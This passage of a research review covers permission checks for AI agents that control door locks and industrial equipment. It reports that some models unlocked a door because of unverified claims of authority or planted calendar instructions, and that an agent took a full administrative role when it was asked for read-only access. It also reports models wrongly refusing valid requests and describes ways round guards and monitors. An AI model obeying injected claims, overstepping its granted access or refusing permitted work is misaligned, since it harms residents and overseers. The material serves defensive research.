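A program that refused everything would be right on 14 of the 17 clips, an accuracy of 82.4%, which is higher than any single model's. Only the set-up with three specialist roles matched that accuracy, and it did so by refusing every time. The researchers therefore report both the share of no-action clips on which the system acted and the share of genuine requests that it completed.

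The same problem appears in larger tests. In their study for Alexa, Zhang, Lange and colleagues pruned language models, removing parts of them so that they could run on cheaper hardware. One small model wrongly refused 7.7% of valid requests before pruning and 80.8% after half of it was removed by one method. The pruned model also declined 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of those. An owner who wants a model small enough to run at home should check how often it refuses valid requests before relying on it.

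A model can also have a low harm rate because it is incapable rather than cautious. In the robot test, one open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, caused harm in only 2.9% of attempts at hazardous tasks. It refused only 3.3% of them and was unable to carry out the rest. A more capable model with the same judgement would cause more harm, so Chang and colleagues also recorded how often each model completed the scenes without a hazard.

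*NetInjectBench* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that manage computer networks. It includes both planted text in alerts and logs and changes that the agent should make. The agent gets credit for making a change only if details such as the device, the approval and the maintenance window match trusted records, so it cannot score well by ignoring every request for a change or believing every claim of approval.

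To interpret both rates, readers also need to know how often each situation occurs. In a hypothetical home, the microphone picks up 500 sentences a day that are not for the assistant and 20 that are. An assistant that wrongly acts on 1% of the first group and completes 95% of the second is right 98.8% of the time, while a program that did nothing would be right 96.2% of the time. The assistant also does something unwanted five times a day, which might be bearable for a lamp, but hardly anyone would accept it for the front door.

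## Experiments comparing permission checks by a model and by fixed rules

Fixed rules are better than a language model at deciding whether an agent may unlock a door, if somebody can write down in advance when the door should open. The most direct evidence is in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, where Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of check on the same requests. Their fixed rules made no mistakes and their best model checker made three. But they designed the test around exact conditions, which favours a program that compares values exactly.

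### A simulated front door

In the experiment, a language model controlled a simulated front-door lock, and another agent in the home sent it a message asking it to unlock the door. The model could read the state of the home, unlock the door or decline. It was supposed to unlock the door only if seven conditions held. These covered whether the sender had a valid lease (a temporary permission for a named action), whether a sensor had recently detected a resident, and whether the home was in a mode that forbids unlocking. The researchers prepared 60 states of the home in which all seven conditions held and 60 in which one of them failed.

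The experiments used four open models, which people can download and run on their own hardware: Gemma 31B, Qwen 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma and Qwen ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made six configurations. Each of the 9,510 episodes was a single request. The main comparison uses 4,320 of them, and most of the rest repeat the two strictest model checks with some randomness in the answers.

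In different set-ups, the model controlling the lock had no rule, a one-line instruction to confirm that the resident was home, or the full written policy and an instruction to read the state first. In another, a separate model that could not operate the lock received the policy, the state and the message, and allowed or denied the request.

| Check | Unauthorised requests carried out: average (range) | Legitimate requests blocked: average (range) |
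|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% (46–100%) | 1% (0–5%) |
| One-line rule | 91% (83–100%) | 4% (0–7%) |
| Full written policy | 25% (7–88%) | 17% (0–72%) |
| Separate model checker | 18% (3–48%) | 9% (0–40%) |
| Fixed policy guard | 0% | 0% |

The models were not given most of the conditions, which makes the unlock rates of 87% and 91% less alarming. A model that followed the one-line rule perfectly would still have unlocked the door in 60% of the unauthorised episodes, because in those the resident was at home and only the lease was wrong. The increase from 87% to 91% comes entirely from Mistral. The other five configurations unlocked the door slightly less often with the rule than without it.

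Testing the model with the full written policy is fairer. In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks under that policy, the model had already read the state that should have stopped it from unlocking.

Results varied widely between models. Without Mistral and Llama, the averages would be 14% for the full policy and 5% for the separate checker. The best checker, Gemma with reasoning, allowed 3 of 120 unauthorised requests and blocked none of the 60 legitimate ones. Without reasoning, Gemma blocked 40% of the legitimate requests, so turning reasoning off could make the lock much less useful to a household.

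### Near misses and unverified claims

Most of the wrongful unlocks by the better models involved values that closely resembled an acceptable one. When given the full policy, the six configurations accepted on average 69% of values that differed only in capitalization, such as "Phone" for "phone". They accepted 50% of values with an extra space or character, 43% of wildcards and partial matches, and 33% of presence readings that were one or two seconds too old. They accepted 14% of clearly different values, and all of those mistakes came from Mistral and Llama. The Gemma and Qwen configurations made none in 288 such episodes.

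A person might make some of the same allowances, since a resident whom a sensor detected 31 seconds ago is probably still there, and "Phone" is probably the same phone. But one of the partial matches was a guest's phone in place of the resident's, and the models did not reliably distinguish harmless allowances from dangerous ones. Two-fifths of the invalid values in the test were near misses or missing altogether, so the 25% and 18% figures do not estimate how often a model would fail in an ordinary home.

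Zhan and colleagues also presented each unauthorised request twice, once as a bare instruction and once with an unverified claim, such as that somebody had confirmed the resident was present. They call the failure "Borrowed Authority" because the sender gains permission merely by claiming to have it. With no rule in place, Mistral unlocked the door in 2 of 60 episodes without a claim and in 53 of 60 with one.

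That jump is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 58 episodes where Mistral did not act, it had read the state and then wrongly stated that it lacked the tools to proceed, so the claim may have overcome confusion rather than caution. Gemma with reasoning is a clearer case, since a claim raised its wrongful unlocks under the one-line rule from 46 to 55 of 60.

Claims had much less effect once the model had the full policy, which warned that claims did not replace the checks. Across the six configurations, adding claims raised wrongful unlocks only from 88 to 95 of 360. With the separate checker, wrongful unlocks fell slightly, from 66 to 62. Warning a model about claims therefore seems to work fairly well, and exact comparison seems to be harder.

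Results were worse when the researchers allowed randomness in the models' answers. Under the full policy, Mistral and Llama each gave different verdicts from one run to another on 26 of the 60 unauthorised states. Llama's rate of wrongful unlocks on requests with a claim rose from 15% to 61%. The original rate was low partly because Llama often reported that all the checks had passed but then failed to call the unlocking tool.

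Leading commercial models are more capable than these four and may attempt fewer forbidden actions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested current coding agents with a 278-word file of written rules and with a fixed gate that blocked forbidden requests. In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the numbers are too small to show whether the written rules helped.

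One of the file's rules also conflicted with some of the tasks. OpenAI's Codex followed the rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68% as a result. Written rules can therefore be an unreliable barrier and still hinder legitimate work.

### How the policy guard decides

The fixed guard in the lock experiment is a program of about 160 lines, including the part that checks changes to its policy. It runs outside the model and handles each request in this order:

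1. It establishes who sent the request. Agents exchange messages through a broker, a program that passes messages between them, and each agent can publish only on its own channel. The guard takes the sender's identity from the channel and refuses the request if the message names somebody else.
2. It reads the current state of the home, without relying on an earlier copy.
3. It checks the lease. The root agent, a trusted program that grants permissions, must have issued it to this sender, and its version number must match that of the home's current state.
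4. It checks the lease's scope, which must include unlocking the front door. A lease for the back door does not count, and neither does one for "all doors".
5. It checks for a resident. The latest presence reading must come from a phone, a camera or the door button, and must be less than 30 seconds old.
6. It refuses if the home is in vacation or lockdown mode.
7. It passes the command on, or records every condition that failed.

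The sender must be attested, meaning that the system itself verifies its identity, because the lease is useless if another agent can pose as its holder. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a set-up in which each message was labelled with its origin but nothing proved that the label was correct.

The lease in this example has no expiry time. It lapses when the version number of the home's state changes, so it might last for days in a house where that number rarely changed. An owner who wants a lease to end after ten minutes would need to add that condition.

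The agent can also use the record of failed conditions. If it learns that the presence reading is 187 seconds old and the limit is 30 seconds, it can ask for a new reading instead of repeating the request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which fixed checks raised task success by blocking a wrong change that would have made the task impossible.

### Four properties of the guard

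Zhan and colleagues set out four properties that a permission check for a physical action should have. Write Π(s, X) for the policy, which is true if sender s may unlock the door when the home is in state X. For the front door, it consists of six required conditions, g₁ to g₆, and one deny condition, d:

Π(s, X) = g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ g₃ ∧ g₄ ∧ g₅ ∧ g₆ ∧ ¬d

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies". Let m be the text of the message, Xₜ the state of the home at time t, and Π′ an updated policy.

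| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The guard admits only requests that satisfy the policy | admit(s, m, t) ⇒ Π(s, Xₜ) |
| Independence from claims | The wording of the message makes no difference | admit(s, m, t) = admit(s, m′, t) for any m and m′ |
| Failing closed | Missing or invalid data leads to a refusal | a field that Π uses is missing or invalid in Xₜ ⇒ ¬admit(s, m, t) |
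| Updates that only tighten | An automatic update can remove permissions but not add any | Π′(s, X) ⇒ Π(s, X) for every s and X |

If a model reads the message when checking permissions, there is no guarantee that claims in the message won't affect its decision, however well it does in tests. A model that received only the sender and the state would not be affected by those claims, but it could still confuse a guest's phone with the resident's.

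The rule about updates addresses software that automatically rewrites an agent's instructions to make the agent more efficient. The researchers cite work in which pruning instructions against task benchmarks removed over 94% of their clauses, including conditions on when to act. The guard keeps the policy in a separate file, so the instructions can change freely without affecting it. A program can tighten the policy by itself, for example by shortening the 30-second window to 15 seconds, but loosening it requires the owner's approval.

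Tightening can also cause harm, though. The test for it would accept a window of a thousandth of a second, which would stop the agent from ever opening the door, even for a resident who relies on voice control. Owners should at least be notified of every tightening.

### Three requests at the front door

Suppose an agent asks three times to unlock the front door, each time saying that the resident is standing outside. The lease is valid for all three requests, and the presence reading comes from the resident's phone.

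| Condition | Reading 12 seconds old | Reading exactly 30 seconds old | Reading 12 seconds old, vacation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent issued the lease to this sender | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lease covers the front door and has the current version number | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Reading comes from an accepted source | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Reading is under 30 seconds old | Holds (12 < 30) | Fails (30 is not < 30) | Holds (12 < 30) |
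| Home is in neither vacation nor lockdown mode | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Decision | Admit | Deny | Deny |

The remark about the resident does not affect any of the decisions. The 30-second cut-off is arbitrary, and a resident searching for their bag may well find it too strict, but the guard applies it the same way every time. In vacation mode, the guard refuses even though a phone seems to be present. This is probably right if somebody has stolen the phone, but annoying if the family has come home early and forgotten to change the mode.

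The guard has a gap in this last condition. According to the paper's appendix, a required condition fails if its data is missing, but a deny condition with missing data does not apply. If the record of the home's mode disappeared during a vacation, the guard would therefore admit a request that met the other conditions, contrary to the researchers' own definition of failing closed. Requiring the mode to be on a list of modes that allow unlocking would fix this. It is generally safer to write "open only if the mode is normal" than "don't open if the mode is vacation".

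### What the perfect score measures

The researchers tested the guard with five policies, for a front door, a garage entry, a night lock, a siren and a camera. It refused all 682 requests that broke a condition and allowed all 150 that met every condition. It ran on a four-core mini PC and typically took about 1 millisecond per decision. The models ran on a powerful graphics processor and typically took 0.4 to 5.4 seconds to handle a request under the full written policy.

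This shows that the guard applies its policy correctly. The researchers generated the 682 violations from the policy's own conditions, so a program that compares values exactly should refuse all of them. The results do not show whether those conditions are right for a front door. When the researchers removed the two conditions on presence, the guard correctly applied this worse policy and admitted all 24 requests in which the reading was too old or came from an unaccepted source.

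The test also sent admitted commands to a test inbox with no lock attached, so the researchers could not observe what would happen if the bolt jammed or the lock reported the wrong position. They also did not test what happens when the broker fails or delivers a message again. The inbox stores commands until the receiving agent collects them. If the lock's agent were offline for an hour, it could receive a command that the guard had admitted based on a reading that was by then an hour old. A short expiry time on each admitted command would prevent this.

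### Attacks that satisfy every condition

Zhan and colleagues describe three kinds of attack that would still succeed. An attacker who takes over the root agent, or anything else that issues leases, can issue a valid lease for a dangerous command. An attacker who falsifies evidence of presence can make an empty house look occupied, because the guard trusts the sensors and the store that holds their readings. An attacker can also exploit any condition that the owner forgot to include. The researchers suggest sensors that can prove their identity, several kinds of evidence for presence, and audits that look for unusual activity.

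The front-door policy itself may have such an omission. If the phone reading only shows that the resident is home, the condition holds even while they are asleep. The guard would then let an agent with a valid lease open the door for a stranger at three in the morning. Requiring a press of the door button at night would help. The night lock's policy does this, with a 15-second window.

The guard's protection also depends on how the root agent decides to issue a lease, which the experiment does not cover. If a language model that read the owner's calendar made that decision, a planted instruction like the one in the Gemini demonstration could mislead it, and the guard would then enforce a permission that the owner never meant to give. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) notes that a fixed gate provides "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral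 guarantee" about the model.

### Policies written by models

Most people who own a smart lock cannot write a formal policy. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ordinary users' rules are usually plain text that the model might not follow, while the most reliable enforcement requires a specialised language or administrator access. A model could solve this problem by translating the owner's wishes into fixed rules once, before any attacker's message arrives.

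The models in the lock experiment were far better at translating written policies into rules than at judging requests. Zhan and colleagues had each of the six configurations translate descriptions of the five policies. Of the 30 translations, 28 passed a fixed set of checks at the first attempt. The other two were by Llama, which had left out a required lease condition and corrected them after receiving the error message. All 30 final policies were equivalent to the researchers' own versions. Mistral translated all five policies correctly at the first attempt, although it had wrongly opened the door in 88% of unauthorised episodes when it had to apply the front-door policy itself.

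The checks would not have caught every mistake. They confirmed only that a policy had the right format, kept the lease conditions, added at least one condition on the state of the home and allowed one sample request, so a policy that left out vacation mode could have passed. The researchers would have noticed the omission by comparing the policy with their own version, but an owner has no such version.

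Models also weaken a policy when asked to. The researchers told each configuration to make unlocking more convenient in two ways, such as accepting readings up to 120 seconds old, and all complied. The test for tightening rejected all 12 of these changes and accepted 12 others that made the policy stricter. *ActPlane* (2026) applies a similar principle to coding agents, which may write rules for the operating system to enforce but must not weaken constraints set by a higher authority.

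*LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) presents CollabIoT, a system that lets homeowners describe what visiting devices may do. CollabIoT turns the description into rules and gives each visiting device signed tokens that list its permitted actions, rate limits and an expiry time. These tokens are similar to the capability that Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare.

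Five models each wrote 40 policies from carefully structured descriptions and the same 40 from looser ones. Every final policy was correct, although the smallest model at first got 20% of one type wrong when the wording was loose. CollabIoT's checks found those errors, and the model then corrected them. When the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, one model's accuracy on that type fell to 70%, and the checks raised it only to 95%, which would be too low for rules about door locks. The researchers wrote the test set themselves.

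A policy can translate the owner's instruction correctly and still grant more than the owner intended. In CollabIoT's main example, a delivery robot needs to unlock the garage door once and lock it once. The owner's instruction sets a limit of two unlocking requests per second, so the resulting policy allows 120 a minute. Before accepting a policy, an owner would learn more from a few of its consequences, such as "the robot could unlock the garage again after it leaves", than from a restatement of the rule.

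Strict rules can also get in people's way. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes friction in field testing as a critical challenge. If the policy program fails, the paper's system blocks every action, which could be dangerous if the agent controls heating in winter.

### Other designs for fixed checks

In *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) built a smart-home assistant that runs entirely on local hardware and uses a fixed program to validate the model's control outputs. Hewitt's main concerns are privacy and reliability when a home depends on a distant data centre. A local validator helps with reliability because it can still block a command when the internet connection is down. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) likewise concludes that good control depends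 on combining the model with a register of devices, the state of the home and a fixed validator.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules, a model's assessment and review by a person. The rules use attribute-based access control, in which permission depends on properties of the request, such as the agent's role, the tool's inputs and what happened earlier in the session. For example, a rule could allow an agent to unlock a door only if the agent has not read any email in the same session. Such rules are more flexible than a list of permitted tools, but the researchers do not report how many dangerous or legitimate actions the system blocks.

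AgentGuard also has a weaker boundary than the lock experiment's guard. A central server makes the decision, but software on the agent's side supplies the agent's identity and role and carries out the refusal. Someone who controlled the agent's computer might be able to falsify the identity and role and prevent the refusal.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address a problem that the front-door policy leaves open, which is where a command originally came from. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result, along with which earlier events each one may depend on. An event is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Applied to the Gemini demonstration, the reasoning would go like this:

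1. An outsider wrote the meeting title, so the calendar result is tainted.
2. The model read that result before it sent the command to open the shutters, so the command is tainted too.
3. A rule denies any tainted command to open doors, windows or shutters.

The guard reaches this conclusion without recognising the title as an attack, and the user's later, harmless message of thanks does not change it. Legitimate requests that depend on the calendar are also tainted, so the owner would have to limit the rule to the more dangerous devices.

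Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the owner wants, that the recorded facts are true and that the system intercepts every action. FORGE treats a fact as false if it cannot establish it. If the calendar tool failed to label an outsider's text as untrusted, FORGE would treat the resulting command as untainted, and a rule that blocks only tainted commands would allow it. This is the same weakness as the missing vacation mode, and the policy can fix it the same way, by requiring proof that a command came from a resident.

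### Situations nobody wrote a rule for

The argument for using a model's judgement is that nobody can list every situation in advance. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes this case for its coding agent, Claude Code. A closed environment is safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability, and constant approval requests wear people out. Anthropic therefore has a model review the agent's actions.

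Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The model checking permissions detected the mismatch. A fixed rule could have blocked that role, but only if someone had anticipated the case.

In Anthropic's test, the checker blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%). In a separate exercise, it missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed to defeat it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic applies most fixed permission rules before the model checks a command, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Missing 7% of deliberate attacks may be acceptable for an agent that runs thousands of different commands, mostly on files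 with backups, but a front door has only two commands, so its owner can write fixed rules for both.

Models are also promising for decisions that depend on personal preference. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions by smartphone users about whether an app should have access to things like their location or camera. A model agreed with the majority of users in up to 86% of cases. When a model given a user's stated preferences disagreed with the user's choice, the user preferred the model's decision on reflection 49% of the time. However, agreement varied greatly between users and was as low as 27% for some.

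Following people's stated preferences more closely sometimes made the outcome less safe, because users tend to grant too much access. The researchers assumed that no app would try to trick the model, and they did not study planted instructions. Their results therefore support using a model to suggest settings, but provide little evidence on whether it could protect a lock from someone trying to get in.

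*LLMAC* (2026) goes further and proposes that a model trained on past access decisions should allow or deny requests. It argues that such a model can learn complex conditions involving time, the stage of a task and relationships between people, though fixed rules can express many of these too. For example, the lock experiment's seven-line policy combines a time limit, the state of the home and a relationship between sender and lease.

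*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) sensibly recommends that if an owner can define a policy concretely and a fixed mechanism can enforce it, the owner should use that mechanism and treat written instructions to the model as guidance only. "Don't unlock the door in vacation mode" is concrete enough, but a model may be the only automatic check available for a vaguer policy such as "Don't let in anybody who seems suspicious."

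An owner can combine the two checks so that a command goes through only if both the fixed rules and the model allow it. The model can then make the policy stricter but never looser. It might block a request to unlock at three in the morning that follows a strange message, even though no rule mentions strange messages. The drawback is more wrongful refusals. Zhan and colleagues did not test the two checks together, but in the lock experiment Gemma would have added almost no wrongful refusals with reasoning switched on, and would have blocked 40% of legitimate requests without it.

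### Commands that never reach the guard

A guard can refuse only the commands that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent on a computer can act, and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. A simple gateway in front of the agent's tools checks one of the 15 routes. The permission system inside the agent's own software checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could in principle check 13.

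Those counts come mostly from reasoning, since the researchers tested only four of the routes. The tests showed that a control may check fewer actions than its position allows. One kernel-level product checked only 7 of 15 test actions and missed all seven tool calls. A model used as a checker has the same limitation. In Claude Code, the model does not check file operations that the program already allows inside the working folder, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

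Five of the routes avoid every control outside the kernel. They include background programs that keep running after the agent's command has finished, and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. A home hub has a close equivalent. If an agent can create an automation that unlocks the door at eight every morning, the hub will later send that command itself, and a guard that checks only the agent's messages will not receive it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez connected their agent to an interface that manages automations as well as devices, so the owner would have to restrict the creation of automations in addition to guarding the unlocking tool.

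A permission check placed closer to the lock covers more of the routes a command can take, but it usually has less information to use. A PIN check inside the lock can apply to remote commands from any source, but the lock has no record of leases or of what the agent has been reading. Shastri and colleagues try to get both wide coverage and enough information by putting a small checking program in front of each device. Every visiting device must present its signed token there. The token carries the information, and the check adds at most 0.3 milliseconds. This approach still depends on the device refusing commands that arrive any other way, such as through the manufacturer's own app.

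Before relying on a control, Toyoda and colleagues test it by sending one action that it must refuse. They continue only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in its records. An owner could test a front door lock the same way, by sending a command it must refuse through each app, voice assistant, schedule and automation that can reach it, and checking whether the bolt moves.

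## Tests of agents connected to industrial controllers

The published tests of agents on industrial controllers are small. One used a machine that sorts metal discs, another used a software replica of two water tanks, and a third provides rules for judging written recommendations without operating any equipment. They are weak evidence of how often an agent would cause harm in a working plant, but more useful for deciding when an agent should only give advice, when it may act, and what it needs to know before acting.

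### A programming assistant with four levels of access

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, Fraunhofer, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers program PLCs (programmable logic controllers). Engineers can ask it to explain an existing program, look for conflicts between interlocks or write new code.

At the start of a project, the engineer loads the plant's list of inputs and outputs, its device labels, its module layout and the programs already running. The assistant searches this material for each request and passes the relevant parts to a language model. Kersting and Benndorf found that agents often wrote correct code only when they had information about the real plant.

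The assistant has four levels of access, and the engineer has to start each step.

| Level | What happens | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | The model answers in text and makes no tool call | Nothing directly |
| 2. Code generation | The model writes a program at the engineer's request and displays it in the chat | The draft program |
| 3. Compilation | The engineer sends the draft to a server, which translates it for the PLC and lists any errors | Nothing on the machine |
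| 4. Deployment | The engineer explicitly confirms, and the program goes onto the PLC | Everything the PLC controls |

Nearly all the physical risk comes with the last step, although an engineer could still act on a wrong answer about an interlock.

Deploying a program also has a longer-lasting effect than sending a single command, because one confirmation covers everything the program does until somebody replaces it. Official guidance therefore recommends a full review of changes to control logic.

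The demonstration machine sorts chrome, red and black discs, which its sensors distinguish by how much light each disc reflects. A conveyor carries the discs past a pneumatic cylinder, which pushes the chrome and red ones into their boxes. The black ones fall into theirs. Another station can fit an insert into a disc.

In the published conversation, the engineer asks whether blue discs are available, and the assistant answers that the plant has only three colours. The engineer then requests a sequence of five discs, some with inserts, and compiles the program. After a further question about black discs, the engineer compiles a new version, deploys it and starts the machine, which runs the sequence.

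At deployment, the engineer also chose to delete values stored in the PLC. This does little harm on a disc sorter, but on a machine that mixes chemicals it could erase the record of what is already in the vessel. An owner could reasonably require separate permissions for loading a program, clearing the memory and starting the machine.

The preliminary results consist of this one demonstration. Kersting and Benndorf present the conversation to show how the assistant is meant to be used, and they give no success rates. They plan to compare the assistant's code with code written without the plant's details.

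The successful compilations are also weak evidence that the code was correct. A compiler checks whether a program is valid, not whether it does what the engineer wanted, so a program that pushed red discs into the chrome box would still compile. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that judging correctness requires hardware tests or expert review.

Earlier systems that they cite checked more than whether a program compiled. One combined a compiler with a grammar checker and formal verification, which tests mathematically whether a program has a required property. This raised its success rate from 47% to 72%. Another, using GPT-4o, produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42% of medium ones. Current models are much more capable, but these figures show why an owner shouldn't treat successful compilation as permission to deploy.

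Adding a level between compilation and deployment, at which the program runs on a simulated machine, would probably catch the misplaced red discs if the simulation matched the real machine. The labels and the list of inputs did not describe the physical layout, so the researchers had to tell the model where the magazines were, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was loaded, and which way the discs travelled. A large plant has far more of this undocumented knowledge, and some of it may be lost when an engineer retires.

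### Judging the recommended action

A model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test for this. Researchers at the company Refiant and Imperial College London released it in August.

The system under test has to put its recommendation into a structured record that includes the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, any checks already made, the system's authority, and how to reverse the action or recover from it. A separate program compares the record with a profile of the plant, which contains its procedures, safety limits and rules about who may do what. No language model judges whether the action is acceptable, so the same version of the program and profile always gives the same record the same verdict.

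A system can have one of three levels of authority:

- At A0, it may explain, recommend checks and suggest that somebody more senior take over, but may not issue direct instructions to change the plant.
- At A1, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve.
- At A2, it may propose actions on its own within a fixed set and fixed operating limits.

An agent's authority can shrink during an incident, for example because the evidence has become unreliable, but the model's assessment that the situation requires more authority cannot expand it.

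The record then has to pass five gates, numbered T0 to T4. Misra and colleagues mention a reactor that has lost its cooling as a case where a correct diagnosis could lead to an unacceptable action. Suppose the temperature in such a reactor is rising and the plant has marked its coolant flow meter as suspect. The procedure requires an operator to confirm the flow before anyone changes the feed of raw material. Two advisory systems, both with A0 authority, correctly diagnose a loss of cooling. One issues an instruction to halve the feed immediately, and the other asks the operator to confirm the flow at another point and call the shift supervisor.

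| Gate | What it checks | "Halve the feed now" | "Confirm the flow and call the supervisor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0: record | The record is complete and valid | Pass | Pass |
| T1: evidence | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | Fail, because it relies on the suspect meter | Pass |
| T2: hazard | The response addresses the danger well enough to justify the action | Pass | Pass |
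| T3: admissibility | Authority, procedure, preconditions, reversibility and escalation | Fail, because A0 does not allow the instruction and nobody has confirmed the flow | Pass |
| T4: consequences | The plant stays within safe limits for a set period | Pass | Pass, if the reactor stays safe during the check |
| Verdict | | Ineligible | Eligible |

Halving the feed is fairly easy to reverse, so reversibility is not the problem here. Emptying the reactor would be much harder to undo, so the system would need stronger evidence to recommend it.

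The cautious response, recommending that the operator wait and check, may also fail. T4 would reject it if the reactor would overheat before the operator finished checking. The plant profile or the evaluation program sets how far into the future T4 applies, so a model cannot pass by considering only the next ten seconds.

A failure at any gate makes the action ineligible, however well it does elsewhere. Only eligible actions receive an overall score, which combines five scores between 0 and 1:

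score = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × admissibility + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

Without the gates, the weighted formula could rank an unauthorised action above a permitted one. An action that scored 0 for admissibility, because the system has no authority to take it, and 1 for everything else would get 0.80. A permitted action that scored 1 for evidence, hazard and admissibility, 0.7 for consequences and 0.2 for usefulness would get 0.75. ADMITBench instead gives the unauthorised action no score, and reports the first gate it failed and every other failed check.

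The rule suits permissions well, because being useful doesn't make a recommendation authorised. But it also makes errors in the profile more serious. If an engineer enters a temperature limit that is too low, the program will always reject good actions, whatever their other strengths, and if the limit is too high, it will consistently allow dangerous ones. Misra and colleagues therefore recommend that people review each profile and record the reason for every rule.

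ADMITBench provides a method for measuring the gap between diagnosis and acceptable action, but its first release reports no results for any model. The release contains two plant profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. One of the column's cases tests whether a system that lacks the authority to adjust the equipment escalates the problem instead. Nobody has yet published how often models pass this case.

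The same project wrote both profiles. The release has no hidden test cases, so a developer could tune a model to the published ones. Misra and colleagues plan to test several models and to add the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with several connected units. Adding the process should show whether the evaluation program works for a more complicated plant without special changes.

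Misra and colleagues built ADMITBench to evaluate systems in advance, and they warn that a pass does not authorise anyone to carry out the recommended action. If an owner ran the same gates on live recommendations, the checks on evidence, authority and procedure would suit the task, since they resemble those of a policy guard. Checking the consequences would be harder, because a simulation would have to finish before the reactor overheated.

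### An agent that can restart a live process

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (September 2026), Le and Stadler of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm describe an agent that decides by itself when to restart equipment during a cyberattack. The agent uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model. It learns by trying many actions in a simulation and gradually favouring those that lead to lower total penalties.

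The researchers built a software replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets: one for traffic between the parts of the network, three for the supervisory computers, and two for the PLCs. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything in the supervisory and control networks. A reset restarts the equipment and changes its login credentials and network address.

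Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of these half-minute periods, or about 14 days of traffic, to learn how an attacker's actions changed the counts. They then trained the agent in a faster simulation, which took about an hour on an ordinary Apple processor. The agent can't tell directly from packet counts how far an attacker has got, so the best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them every period.

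The agent's willingness to interrupt the plant depends on costs that the researchers chose:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tank's process remains tampered with for one period | 10 |
| An intruder has gained access to a supervisory computer, per period | 1.5 |
| The intruder has also learned from it how to control the PLCs, per period | 3.5 |
| Reset one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Reset one tank's process | 3 |
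| Reset everything | 12 |

Suppose the agent estimates a 40% chance that someone has tampered with a tank. Leaving the tank alone has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4 over the next period, while a reset costs 3. A rule that compared only these two numbers would reset the tank, despite a 60% chance that it was running normally. The simple threshold rule that Le and Stadler used for comparison works much like this. The trained agent also takes later periods into account.

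These costs therefore work as a permission policy. If the researchers had set the cost of resetting a process at 30 instead of 3, the agent would have needed much stronger evidence or a longer-lasting threat to justify a reset. An owner should set these values with the people who run the process, since a security team may not know what an interruption costs.

The researchers tested the agent against three kinds of attacker, with 20 runs for each. In the replica, its total cost was lower than that of two simpler trained agents and close to that of an agent with full information about the attack. In the simulation, it also did better than the threshold rule. But total cost combines the harm from attacks with the cost of resets, so the results do not show how often the agent restarted a healthy process, which is the most important missing number for someone deciding whether to allow restarts.

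The comparison with full information also favors the agent more than it appears to. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves. A real defender would not have an accurate model of a new attacker. Le and Stadler did not test whether the method works on other networks or against other types of attack.

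Pogorelec also raises a permission problem: the agent restarts a running process based on packet counts, which interrupts the plant's operation. The counts do not include the tank's level or whether anything else depends on it. The cost of a reset is always 3, whatever the process is doing. This may be acceptable for a storage tank, but for some processes a badly timed restart could do more harm than the intruder. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety.

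There is a reasonable case for letting such an agent act alone, although its actions carry very different risks and an owner doesn't have to permit all of them. An intruder can tamper with a process within minutes, possibly at night when nobody is monitoring the network. Following the advice from CISA and its partners to limit unsupervised control by AI would slow the response to such an attack.

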